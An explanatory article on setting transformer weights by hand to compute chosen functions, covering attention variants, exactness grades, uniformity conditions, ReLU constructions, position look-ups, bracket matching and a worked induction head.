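# Setting transformer weights by hand to compute a chosen function, and the limits on what such weights can do

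## What it means to write a transformer's weights by hand

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors and updates those vectors layer by layer. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and essentially all large language models now use it. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Normally, training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of data. A person or a program can also set them directly, so that the network computes a function chosen in advance, such as copying the symbol at a given position. A *construction* is an explicit choice of every weight, with an argument that the resulting network computes the target function.

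Most constructions come from theorists who want to know which problems transformers can solve. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gathered the techniques from a literature in which almost every paper had its own notation and assumptions about the network. Those assumptions matter because the designer usually takes the architecture as given (the number of layers, the length of the vectors, the type of attention and normalisation) and chooses only the weights.

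### The network as a function

The input is a string of $n$ symbols, or tokens, $w_1 \dots w_n$. The network first maps each token to a vector of $d$ real numbers by adding two parts:

$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i).$$

The word embedding WE depends only on the token, and the position encoding PE only on its place in the string. Phuong and Hutter (2022) write in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that without PE, the model would treat its input as a "bag of words". Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of the position, but constructions often use simpler quantities such as $i$, $1/i$ or $i/n$.

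The vector at each position is the *residual stream*. Every later component reads from it and adds its result to it, so a designer can reserve some coordinates for inputs and leave others at zero until a layer fills them.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. An attention head has four matrices. Three of them produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, and the head then computes

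$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The word "weight" has two senses. The designer sets the weights in the matrices once, while the network computes the attention weights afresh for every input. In language models, a causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j > i$, so no position receives information from later ones. A layer may have several heads, and it adds their outputs together.

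After attention comes the feed-forward layer, a small two-layer network that acts on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The function $\max(0, z)$, applied to each coordinate, is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The whole layer computes a continuous piecewise-linear function, which has finitely many flat pieces that join without jumps.

Finally, an output layer applies one more linear map. For a yes-or-no question, it produces a single number at one position, usually the last, and the sign of that number is the answer. For a language model, it produces a score for each symbol in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This definition of a transformer doesn't depend on how its weights were chosen. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, call any architecture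 with fixed parameter values a "trained transformer", even if nobody trained it.

### Softmax and hard attention

The formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ is the softmax function. Since an exponential is never zero, softmax attention gives every visible position a positive weight. Many proofs replace softmax with something simpler. *Unique-hard attention* puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. *Average-hard attention* divides the weight equally among all the positions that tie for the highest score. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) defines average-hard attention as the limit of softmax attention when the scores are divided by a temperature $\tau$ that goes to zero.

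For scores of 3, 3 and 1, leftmost unique-hard attention gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, average-hard attention gives ½, ½ and 0, and softmax gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Of the three, only softmax is widely used in practice (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). A construction that relies on hard attention therefore needs a further argument before it applies to an ordinary transformer.

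### Layer normalisation

Practical transformers also rescale their vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \varepsilon}} + \beta .$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are also weights, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

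Normalisation can be applied in two places. If $F$ is an attention or feed-forward sublayer, the original *post-norm* design computes $\mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$. The *pre-norm* design, now standard because it trains more stably, computes $x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ and normalises once more after the last layer. Many constructions omit normalisation, even though it can drastically change what a transformer can express.

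### Grades of exactness

"This network computes that function" can mean several things of very different strength, and one small attention head is enough to tell them apart. Suppose the head should copy the bit at position 2 of a four-bit string. Let the vector at position $j$ be $(v_j, m_j, 1, 0)$. Its coordinates are the bit itself, a marker from the position encoding that equals 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, a constant, and an empty slot for the result. The weights are

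$$W_Q = (0,0,c,0), \qquad W_K = (0,1,0,0), \qquad W_V = (1,0,0,0),$$

and $W_O$ writes the result into the empty slot. Keys have length 1, so the score is $c$ at position 2 and 0 everywhere else. The *score gap*, the difference between the highest score and the next highest, is $c$.

On the string 1011, the right answer is 0. The other three positions each hold a 1, and softmax gives them some weight, so the output is $3/(e^c + 3)$.

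| $c$ | Attention weight on position 2 | Output on 1011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 120 | 1, less about 2 × 10⁻⁵² | about 2 × 10⁻⁵² |
| any positive $c$, hard attention | 1 | 0 |

A construction is *exact over the reals* if the output equals the target for every allowed input when arithmetic has no rounding. This head is exact with hard attention, but with softmax it is not exact for any finite $c$. Softmax can still compute some functions exactly. At $c = 0$, for example, the head computes the mean of the four bits, ¾, with no error.

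The row for $c = 5$ is *exact after rounding*. The output rounds to 0, the correct bit, and rounding also gives the correct bit for every other four-bit string. Constructions of this grade usually work only up to a maximum length. On a string of $n$ bits, the error is largest when all the other $n-1$ bits differ from the wanted one, and it is then $(n-1)/(e^5 + n - 1)$. This is below one half as long as $n - 1$ is less than $e^5$, about 148.4, so the head works up to length 149 and fails on some string of length 150. A feed-forward layer can do the rounding with a steep ramp from 0 to 1 if the outputs stay at least a known distance from the threshold.

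At $c = 120$ the head is *exact in a given number format*. Standard software subtracts the highest score from every score before taking exponentials, and *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) includes this step in its definition of the network. Position 2 then contributes $e^0 = 1$, and each other position contributes $e^{-120}$, about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so these smaller contributions round to zero and the output is exactly 0. Yang and colleagues describe this as a general way to make softmax coincide with average-hard attention.

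Such a result holds only for a particular number format and order of operations, so it has to state both. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) defines a fixed-point arithmetic with $p$ binary digits on each side of the point, which rounds after each operation and clamps anything too large to the largest available number. For $p = 2$ that number is 3.75. Adding 1 to 3.75 and then subtracting 1 gives 2.75, while subtracting first gives 3.75. A construction that is exact over the reals also may not be exact in a number format. For example, the mean of the bits 1, 0 and 0 is ⅓, which no binary format can store exactly.

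A weaker standard requires only that the correct symbol be the *highest-scoring output*. Suppose the output layer gives the symbol "1" a score equal to the head's output $y$, and the symbol "0" a score of $1 - y$. At $c = 2$, the string 1011 yields 0.711 for "0" and 0.289 for "1", so the correct symbol, "0", scores higher. But its probability after the final softmax is only about 60 per cent, so a program that samples from the probabilities would print the wrong bit four times in ten. Theoretical work on yes-or-no problems often uses a similar standard, in which only the sign of the output matters. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) also describes a stricter standard, which limits the cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) on every string.

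The weakest grade is *accuracy on a test set*. At $c = 1$ the head, after rounding, is right on 14 of the 16 four-bit strings, or 87.5 per cent. It fails on 1011 and 0100, where the wanted bit differs from the other three. The head would score perfectly on a test set that omitted those two strings.

### What may depend on the length of the input

A transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so one set of weights defines a function on strings of every length. Many constructions still let something vary with the length $n$, and restrictions on this are called *uniformity* conditions. The position encoding or the number of digits in the arithmetic may depend on $n$. Strobl and colleagues consider the dependence stronger when the weights themselves change with $n$, because a different model would then have to be learned from data for each maximum length. The dependence is stronger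 still when the vector length $d$ grows with $n$, since the number of weights then grows too.

Writing weights by hand can take a lot of care, as the example of parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s) shows. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak published a two-layer construction whose weights are the same at every length, but its position encoding contains $i/n$ and so changes with the length $n$. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes that dependence but uses three layers.

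Their proof contains a lemma that also shows how little "the same weights at every length" guarantees. Take any function $f$ of the length, and set the position encoding to

$$p(1) = f(1), \qquad p(i) = i f(i) - (i-1) f(i-1) \quad \text{for } i \ge 2 .$$

A head with zero queries gives all positions equal weight, so it outputs the mean of the encoding values $p(1), \dots, p(n)$. Their sum simplifies to $n f(n)$, so the mean is $f(n)$. For example, to obtain 1, 0 and 1 at lengths 1, 2 and 3, the encoding needs the values 1, −1 and 3.

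The function $f$ need not be computable. For example, let $f(n)$ be 1 if the $n$-th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. A one-layer transformer with fixed weights then "solves" the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The position encoding already contains the answers, and the attention layer only reads them out.

A single uncomputable parameter can also let a transformer decide an undecidable question. Dooley and colleagues use Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, which is a definite number between 0 and 1 that no algorithm can compute. Uniform attention, without position encoding, finds the fraction $x$ of 1s in the string. The feed-forward layer then computes $\max(0, \Omega - x)$, and the network accepts if the result is positive. It therefore accepts exactly the strings whose fraction of 1s is below Ω, and no algorithm can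 decide which strings those are.

A result also means little if the network's size can grow without restriction. There are only finitely many strings of bounded length, so a feed-forward layer with one hidden unit per string can store the answers as a table. Such a network exists for every function on those strings, so we learn nothing about a particular function from the fact that it has one.

The usual remedy is to require that whatever depends on length be easy to compute. Yang and colleagues allow the weights to depend on a maximum length $N$, but ask authors to state how the number of weights grows with $N$ and how hard the weights are to compute from $N$. London and Kanade formalize this condition by requiring one Turing machine to produce all the weights for length $n$ and another to produce the position encoding for any given position, both using only memory proportional to the logarithm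 of $n$. The weights may then differ from length to length, but they cannot encode the answers to an undecidable problem.

### What a construction proves

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, and therefore that the architecture can compute the function. If the argument is sound, no experiment can overturn this result. When a proof shows that no weights can compute a function, training cannot succeed either, which is why Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability.

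Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, point out that whether training would ever arrive at such weights is a separate and less studied question. Parity, for example, has exact constructions, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers fail to fit even their training data on it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that parity is unlearnable from a random start once the inputs are long enough.

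A construction is also poor evidence about how a trained model works, even when the two agree on every input, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In the copying head above, a query of $c$ with a key of 1 gives the same score as a query of 1 with a key of $c$. That difference is trivial, but two networks can also reach the same outputs by quite different algorithms. Finding out which algorithm a trained model uses requires examining that model.

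## Proofs by construction: the basic operations and how they are joined

Theorists usually set a transformer's weights by building small operations, proving that each one works, and joining them. Yang and colleagues give matrices for more than a dozen such operations, and the 2026 journal version of their paper adds numpy code and unit tests. Feed-forward layers do the arithmetic and logic within a single position, and attention brings in the values this requires from other positions.

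### Arithmetic and logic at one position

The smallest useful feed-forward layer passes a number through unchanged. It uses two hidden units, because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Other linear functions, such as sums and differences, use the same pair of units with different matrices around them.

Bends come from shifted units. Suppose a continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable has $n$ pieces with slopes $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and bends at $t_1 < \dots < t_{n-1}$. If its first piece is the line $a + m_1 x$, then

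$$f(x) = a + m_1 x + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (m_{k+1} - m_k)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t_k).$$

To the left of $t_1$, every term in the sum is zero. Each time $x$ passes a bend, one more term becomes active and changes the slope by the amount required there. The layer needs one hidden unit per bend and two for the linear part, for a total of $n+1$. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ clips a number to the range from 0 to 1.

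The maximum of two numbers is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$, which gives the weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_1 = b_2 = 0 .$$

On the input (3, 5), the hidden units hold 3, 0 and 2, and the output is 5. Changing the last row of $W_1$ to $(1, -1)$ and the last entry of $W_2$ to $-1$ makes the network compute the minimum instead.

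One hidden layer can't compute the maximum of three numbers, however wide it is. Each hidden unit bends the function along a whole plane, by the same amount everywhere on that plane, so a sum of these units can't produce a bend that stops partway. The maximum of $x$, $y$ and $z$ has such a bend. It bends along the plane $x = y$ where $z$ is smaller than both, but not where $z$ is larger, because there the maximum is $z$.

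*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers can compute every continuous piecewise-linear function exactly, in any number of variables. The older method computes the maximum of $n$ numbers with a tree of pairwise maxima. It needs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hidden layers, which researchers had conjectured was the minimum. A transformer's feed-forward layer has only one hidden layer, so the designer has to use two transformer layers and switch off the attention between them.

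Reducing depth can require much wider layers. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, used proof search in Lean with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to find a general network for the maximum of $N$ numbers, with widths of order $N^2$ and $2^{O(N \log N)}$. The formula gives widths of 7 and 5 for three numbers, and 22 and 315,872 for six. Special constructions are much narrower. For example, the network in Myrisiotis (2026), *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, handles six numbers with widths 17 and 41. But a tree of pairwise maxima handles six numbers in three hidden layers with at most nine units in each, so a designer who can use a third hidden layer would choose the tree.

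The networks with two hidden layers need weights such as ⅙, which binary floating-point formats cannot store exactly. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) shows that two hidden layers with rational weights can compute the maximum of 10, 11 or 12 numbers, but not if every weight is a finite decimal fraction. Every binary floating-point number is a finite decimal fraction, so no network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights can compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, even if the computer performs the arithmetic without rounding.

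Logic is easier, because the inputs take only two values. Let $\phi$ be any function from $m$ bits to one bit. The layer has one hidden unit for each of the $2^m$ possible inputs $\xi$, and that unit computes

$$h_\xi = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (\text{number of bits in which } x \text{ differs from } \xi)\big).$$

This is 1 if $x = \xi$ and 0 for every other bit string. The output layer adds up the units for which $\phi(\xi) = 1$. For exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, the weights are

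$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_2 = 0 .$$

On the input (1, 0), only the third hidden unit is positive, and the output is 1.

The method always works, but it takes 1,024 hidden units for ten bits and more than a million for twenty. Many functions can be computed with fewer. The parity of $m$ bits, for example, depends only on their sum, so it can be computed by a zigzag that is 0 at even sums and 1 at odd sums. This zigzag has $m$ linear pieces between 0 and $m$, so it needs $m+1$ units by the one-variable formula, or 11 for ten bits.

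A conditional returns $x$ if the bit $p$ is 1 and $y$ if it is 0. For $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, two hidden units suffice:

$$\mathrm{if}(p, x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + p - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - p).$$

When $p = 1$, the first term is $x$ and the second is 0; when $p = 0$, the first is 0 and the second is $y$. The same idea works for any bounded range, but no ReLU network with fixed weights can compute the conditional for unbounded $x$ and $y$, because its output can change by at most some constant when $p$ goes from 0 to 1, whereas the conditional has to change by $|x - y|$.

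All these layers sit inside a transformer that adds their output to their input. To replace a value instead, the designer cancels the input with extra hidden units. If a feed-forward layer $f$ has matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the layer with

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} W_1 \\ I \\ -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_1' = \begin{pmatrix} b_1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} W_2 & -I & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_2' = b_2$$

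computes $f(x) - x$, and the residual connection turns this into $f(x)$. The price is two hidden units for every coordinate to be cleared.

### Where a ReLU layer is only approximate

A comparison such as "is $x$ greater than zero?" jumps from 0 to 1. A ReLU layer is continuous, so it can only replace the jump with a ramp:

$$\mathrm{GT}_\varepsilon(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

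This is 0 for $x \le 0$ and 1 for $x \ge \varepsilon$, so it is wrong only for $0 < x < \varepsilon$. A test for equality with zero uses the tent function $\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\varepsilon) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)\big)/\varepsilon$, which is 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 for $|x| \ge \varepsilon$.

The inexact zone matters only if an input can fall inside it. If $x$ is always an integer, $\varepsilon = 1$ makes both tests exact. But attention usually gives counts as fractions of the input length $n$, and two such fractions can differ by as little as $1/n$. The designer then has to choose $\varepsilon$ for a maximum length, and the weights $1/\varepsilon$ grow with that length.

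Products of two activations fail for a different reason. Multiplying by a constant is linear and therefore exact, but the surface $xy$ is curved, and a function with finitely many flat pieces cannot match it on any region. Yang and colleagues approximate it with a different activation, the Gaussian error linear unit or GELU, which is $x$ times the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Near zero it behaves like $x/2 + x^2/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The linear parts and the squares of the single variables cancel in the combination

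$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\mathrm{GELU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(y)\big) = xy + e(x,y), \qquad |e(x,y)| \le \tfrac14 (|x|+|y|)^3 .$$

Three hidden units can approximate a product. At $x = y = 0.1$ they give 0.00988 instead of 0.01, but at $x = y = 1$ they give 0.34 instead of 1. Dividing both inputs by some $s$ and multiplying the output by $s^2$ divides the error bound by $s$. With $s = 10$, the product of 1 and 1 comes out as 0.988. No finite $s$ removes the error, and on actual hardware a large $s$ also magnifies rounding error.

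The obstacle disappears in a *gated* feed-forward layer. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) tested layers that multiply two linear maps of the input, coordinate by coordinate, after applying an activation to one of them. With ReLU as the activation, two hidden units are enough:

$$xy = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\cdot y - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\cdot y .$$

The same identity holds for the activation $\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$, because $\mathrm{Swish}(x) - \mathrm{Swish}(-x) = x$. Whether a product is exact over the reals therefore depends on an architectural detail that is treated as a matter of convenience in many constructions.

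### Averages and neighbours

The simplest use of attention is to average. Setting $W_Q = W_K = 0$ makes all scores equal, so softmax gives every unmasked position the same weight. With $W_V = I$ and a causal mask, position $i$ receives the exact mean of the vectors at positions 1 to $i$.

A transformer counts by averaging. If a coordinate is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, its mean at position $i$ is the number of opening brackets so far, divided by $i$. If another coordinate is 1 only at the start symbol, its mean is $1/i$, counting the start symbol as position 1. Constructions often keep both fractions, because dividing the first by the second gives the count.

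Averaging can also find the beginning of the string. Suppose the encoding of position $i$ is $(-1)^i$. A causal averaging head with $W_V = -1$ then outputs 1, 0, ⅓, 0, ⅕ and so on. The output is 1 at the first position and never more than ⅓ after it. The single unit $\tfrac32\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c - \tfrac13)$ turns this output $c$ into a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. The gap between the first output and the later ones does not shrink as the string grows, so the same weights are exact at every length.

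Yang and colleagues fetch the previous token using the same alternating encoding and hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the rightmost position. One head gives even positions a score of 1 and odd positions a score of $-1$. At position 5, the visible scores are $-1, 1, -1, 1, -1$, and the rightmost maximum is position 4. This head finds the predecessor whenever the current position $i$ is odd, and a second head with the opposite signs finds it whenever $i$ is even. A feed-forward conditional, which requires values in a bounded range, then uses $(-1)^i$ to select the correct head's output. The first-position marker supplies a 0 where there is no predecessor.

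A strict causal mask, which hides each position from itself, makes all this unnecessary. The last visible position is then the predecessor, so attention can select it by giving all visible positions equal scores and breaking ties in favor of the rightmost.

If an architecture offers only average-hard attention, a small bonus can break ties. Let $\gamma$ be the score gap. Adding $\gamma j/n$ to the score of each position $j$ makes the rightmost of any equally scored positions win. Any two bonuses differ by less than $\gamma$, so a lower score cannot overtake a higher one. Subtracting the bonus instead favours the leftmost position.

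### Looking up a position by its number

In an index look-up, each position $i$ holds an address $q_i$ and must retrieve the value stored at that address. The query encodes $q_i$, the key encodes the position $j$, and the score must be highest at $j = q_i$. Under hard attention, any encoding that meets this condition retrieves the value exactly, but encodings differ in how many coordinates they use.

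*One-hot codes* represent position $j$ by a vector with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The score is 1 at the addressed position and 0 at all others. The residual stream needs $2N+1$ coordinates to hold an address, a position and a value for strings of up to $N$ tokens.

*Almost-orthogonal codes* save space by letting the zeros be slightly off. Each position gets a random vector of $m$ entries, all equal to $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Its dot product with itself is 1, and with high probability its dot product with any other position's vector is at most $\varepsilon$ in size. Yang and colleagues give a sufficient length:

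$$m = \left\lceil \frac{12k}{\varepsilon^2} \log(2N) \right\rceil ,$$

where the chance of failure is at most $1/N^k$. With $\varepsilon = ¼$ the scores at the right and wrong positions are still at least ½ apart. The width grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but the constant is large.

*Quadratic codes* need no more coordinates for a long string than for a short one. They put $1$, $j$ and $j^2$ in the position encoding and use the query and key

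$$\mathbf q_i = \begin{pmatrix} q_i \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf k_j = \begin{pmatrix} 2j \\ -j^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf q_i \cdot \mathbf k_j = 2 q_i j - j^2 = q_i^2 - (j - q_i)^2 .$$

(The scores here leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which a constant factor in $W_Q$ can undo.) The last form shows why this works: the score falls with the squared distance from the address. For $q_i = 3$, positions 1 to 4 score

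| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \cdot 3 \cdot j$ | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| $j^2$ | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Score | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The correct position scores 1 higher than the next best, for every address and every length. Dividing the whole query by $i$ leaves the maximum at the same position but shrinks the gap to $1/i$. A count that an averaging head has computed as $q_i/i$ can therefore serve as an address, as long as $1/i$ is also available.

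With $\varepsilon = ¼$ and $k = 1$, the three codes need the following widths, counting the address, the position and one value:

| Code | Score gap | Width for $N$ = 1,000 | Width for $N$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 | 2,001 | 2,000,001 |
| Almost-orthogonal | at least ½ | 2,921 | 5,573 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 5 | 5 |

By this formula, random codes need more width than one-hot codes for a thousand positions, and need less only beyond about 1,500. The quadratic code is much narrower than either, but it needs more numerical precision. Standard 32-bit floating point stores every whole number exactly up to $2^{24}$, which is $4{,}096^2$. From position 4,097 on, it rounds some of the squares, and the rounding error can be as large as the gap of 1. Another constant-width code relies on layer normalisation, which a later section covers.

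With softmax, all three look-ups are only approximate, for the same reason as the copying head above.

### Joining the pieces

To join operations, a designer treats each coordinate of the residual stream as a variable that a single layer sets. The transformer then resembles a program without loops or jumps, in which each line computes a new variable from earlier ones.

The recipes above assume that their inputs sit in particular coordinates. The *routing lemma* lets a designer ignore this. If $R$ is a matrix that picks out and rearranges coordinates before a layer, and $L$ is one that places the results after it, then the combined operation is again a single layer of the same kind. For a feed-forward layer, the new weights are

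$$W_1' = W_1 R, \qquad b_1' = b_1, \qquad W_2' = L W_2, \qquad b_2' = L b_2 ,$$

and for attention they are $W_Q R$, $W_K R$ and $L W_V R$. To take the maximum of coordinates 4 and 7 and put it in coordinate 9, the designer multiplies the small matrices for the maximum by matrices of zeros and ones. This costs no extra layer.

*Serial composition* puts one network on top of another, and their depths add up. *Parallel composition* runs two networks side by side in separate coordinates. Each weight matrix of the combined network has the two original matrices as diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere, so neither network affects the other. If one network is shallower, the designer pads it with layers that do nothing. The combined network is as deep as the deeper of the two if each layer can have several heads, but with a single head per layer the designer has to stack the layers, which takes more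 depth. Yang and colleagues state parallel composition only for transformers without layer normalisation, which would rescale both networks by a common factor.

Composing exact pieces gives an exact construction, but the error from an approximate piece carries into later layers. A ReLU layer whose input is off by $\delta$ produces an output off by at most $K\delta$, where $K$ depends on its weights. The same holds for attention if the activations are bounded and $\delta$ is at most 1. These constants multiply over many layers, so constructions for discrete problems usually insert a ramp whenever a value should be a bit. The ramp is flat around both bit values, so it removes a small error completely.

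Checking brackets shows how few pieces a real problem can take. A string of opening and closing brackets is balanced if no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and the totals agree. The construction uses four coordinates and two layers:

1. The embedding sets $o_i$ to $1$ for an opening and $-1$ for a closing bracket.
2. The first attention layer averages these numbers. If $B_i$ is the surplus of opening brackets up to position $i$, the result is $B_i/i$.
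3. The first feed-forward layer computes $E_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(-B_i/i)$, which is positive only where closing brackets are in the majority.
4. The second attention layer averages $E_1, \dots, E_i$ to give $t_i$, which is positive if there has been a violation anywhere so far.

For the string `())(`, the coordinates take these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $o_i$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
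| $B_i/i$ | 1 | 0 | −⅓ | 0 |
| $E_i$ | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| $t_i$ | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

At the last position the totals agree, but $t_4$ is positive because of the violation at position 3. The last feed-forward layer can add $|B_n/n|$ to $t_n$, and the network rejects the string if the sum is positive. This test is exact over the reals at every length, even with softmax, since both attention layers only average. Outputting an actual 0 or 1 is harder because $t_n$ can be as small as $1/n^2$ for a bad string, so a ramp that turns it into a bit works only up to a chosen maximum length.

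### A complete induction head

An *induction head* continues a pattern. If the current symbol is A, it finds the last earlier A and predicts the symbol that followed it. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 for a mechanism they had found in small trained models, and it has since become a standard exercise for constructions. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, one layer of attention has a problem: the symbol to be predicted and the current A share no information at the start. A first layer therefore gives each position a copy of its predecessor. (A proof that one layer is too few unless it is very large comes later.)

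The alphabet is A, B, C, with a start symbol at position 0. The residual stream has twelve coordinates: three ($e$) for the current symbol, three ($p$) for the previous symbol, three ($r$) for the prediction, and one each for $1$, $j$ and $j^2$. Each letter has a one-hot code in $e$, and the start symbol has all zeros there. Both $p$ and $r$ start at zero. Every layer has one head with a causal mask and rightmost hard attention, and the feed-forward layers do nothing.

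Layer 1 is a quadratic look-up of the address $i - 1$. With the coordinates in the order $(e, p, r, 1, j, j^2)$, where the first three entries stand for blocks of three, its matrices are

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

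and $W_O$ places the value in $p$. The score is $2(i-1)j - j^2$, so every position after the start copies the symbol of its predecessor.

Layer 2 compares symbols:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $W_O$ places the value in $r$. The query is the current symbol and the key is the previous symbol at position $j$. Their dot product is 1 if position $j$ comes directly after an occurrence of the current symbol, and 0 otherwise. (The written recipe in the *Cookbook* has the labels of the queries and keys the other way round.) On the string ABACA, the two layers produce the following:

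| Position $i$ | Symbol | Previous symbol (layer 1) | Scores at positions 0 to $i$ (layer 2) | Position selected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | A | none | 0, 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | B | A | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | B |
| 3 | A | B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | B |
| 4 | C | A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | C |
| 5 | A | C | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | C |

At position 3, the only earlier A was followed by B, so the head predicts B. At position 5, positions 2 and 4 tie, and the tie-breaking rule selects the more recent one, position 4, which holds C. If the current symbol has not occurred before, all scores are 0, so the rule selects the rightmost position, which is the current one, and the head repeats the current symbol. Yang and colleagues use the same convention.

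The tie-breaking rule affects which function the weights compute. With average-hard attention in layer 2, position 5 would receive half of B and half of C. In general, it would receive each symbol in proportion to how often that symbol has followed an A, so the most frequent one would have the largest share. Yang and colleagues find the most frequent symbol differently, using a counter for every pair of symbols and a series of comparisons. Averaging avoids the counters, but if the current symbol has not appeared before, it returns a mixture of all visible positions.

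Other constructions need different architectures. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers are enough for the basic induction head. The construction in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses no position encoding and takes three layers: the first recovers the positions, the second uses a strict causal mask to fetch the previous token, and the third does the matching. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the task to sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols instead of one. Two layers are still enough for any $k$, but this construction also uses feed-forward layers and normalisation.

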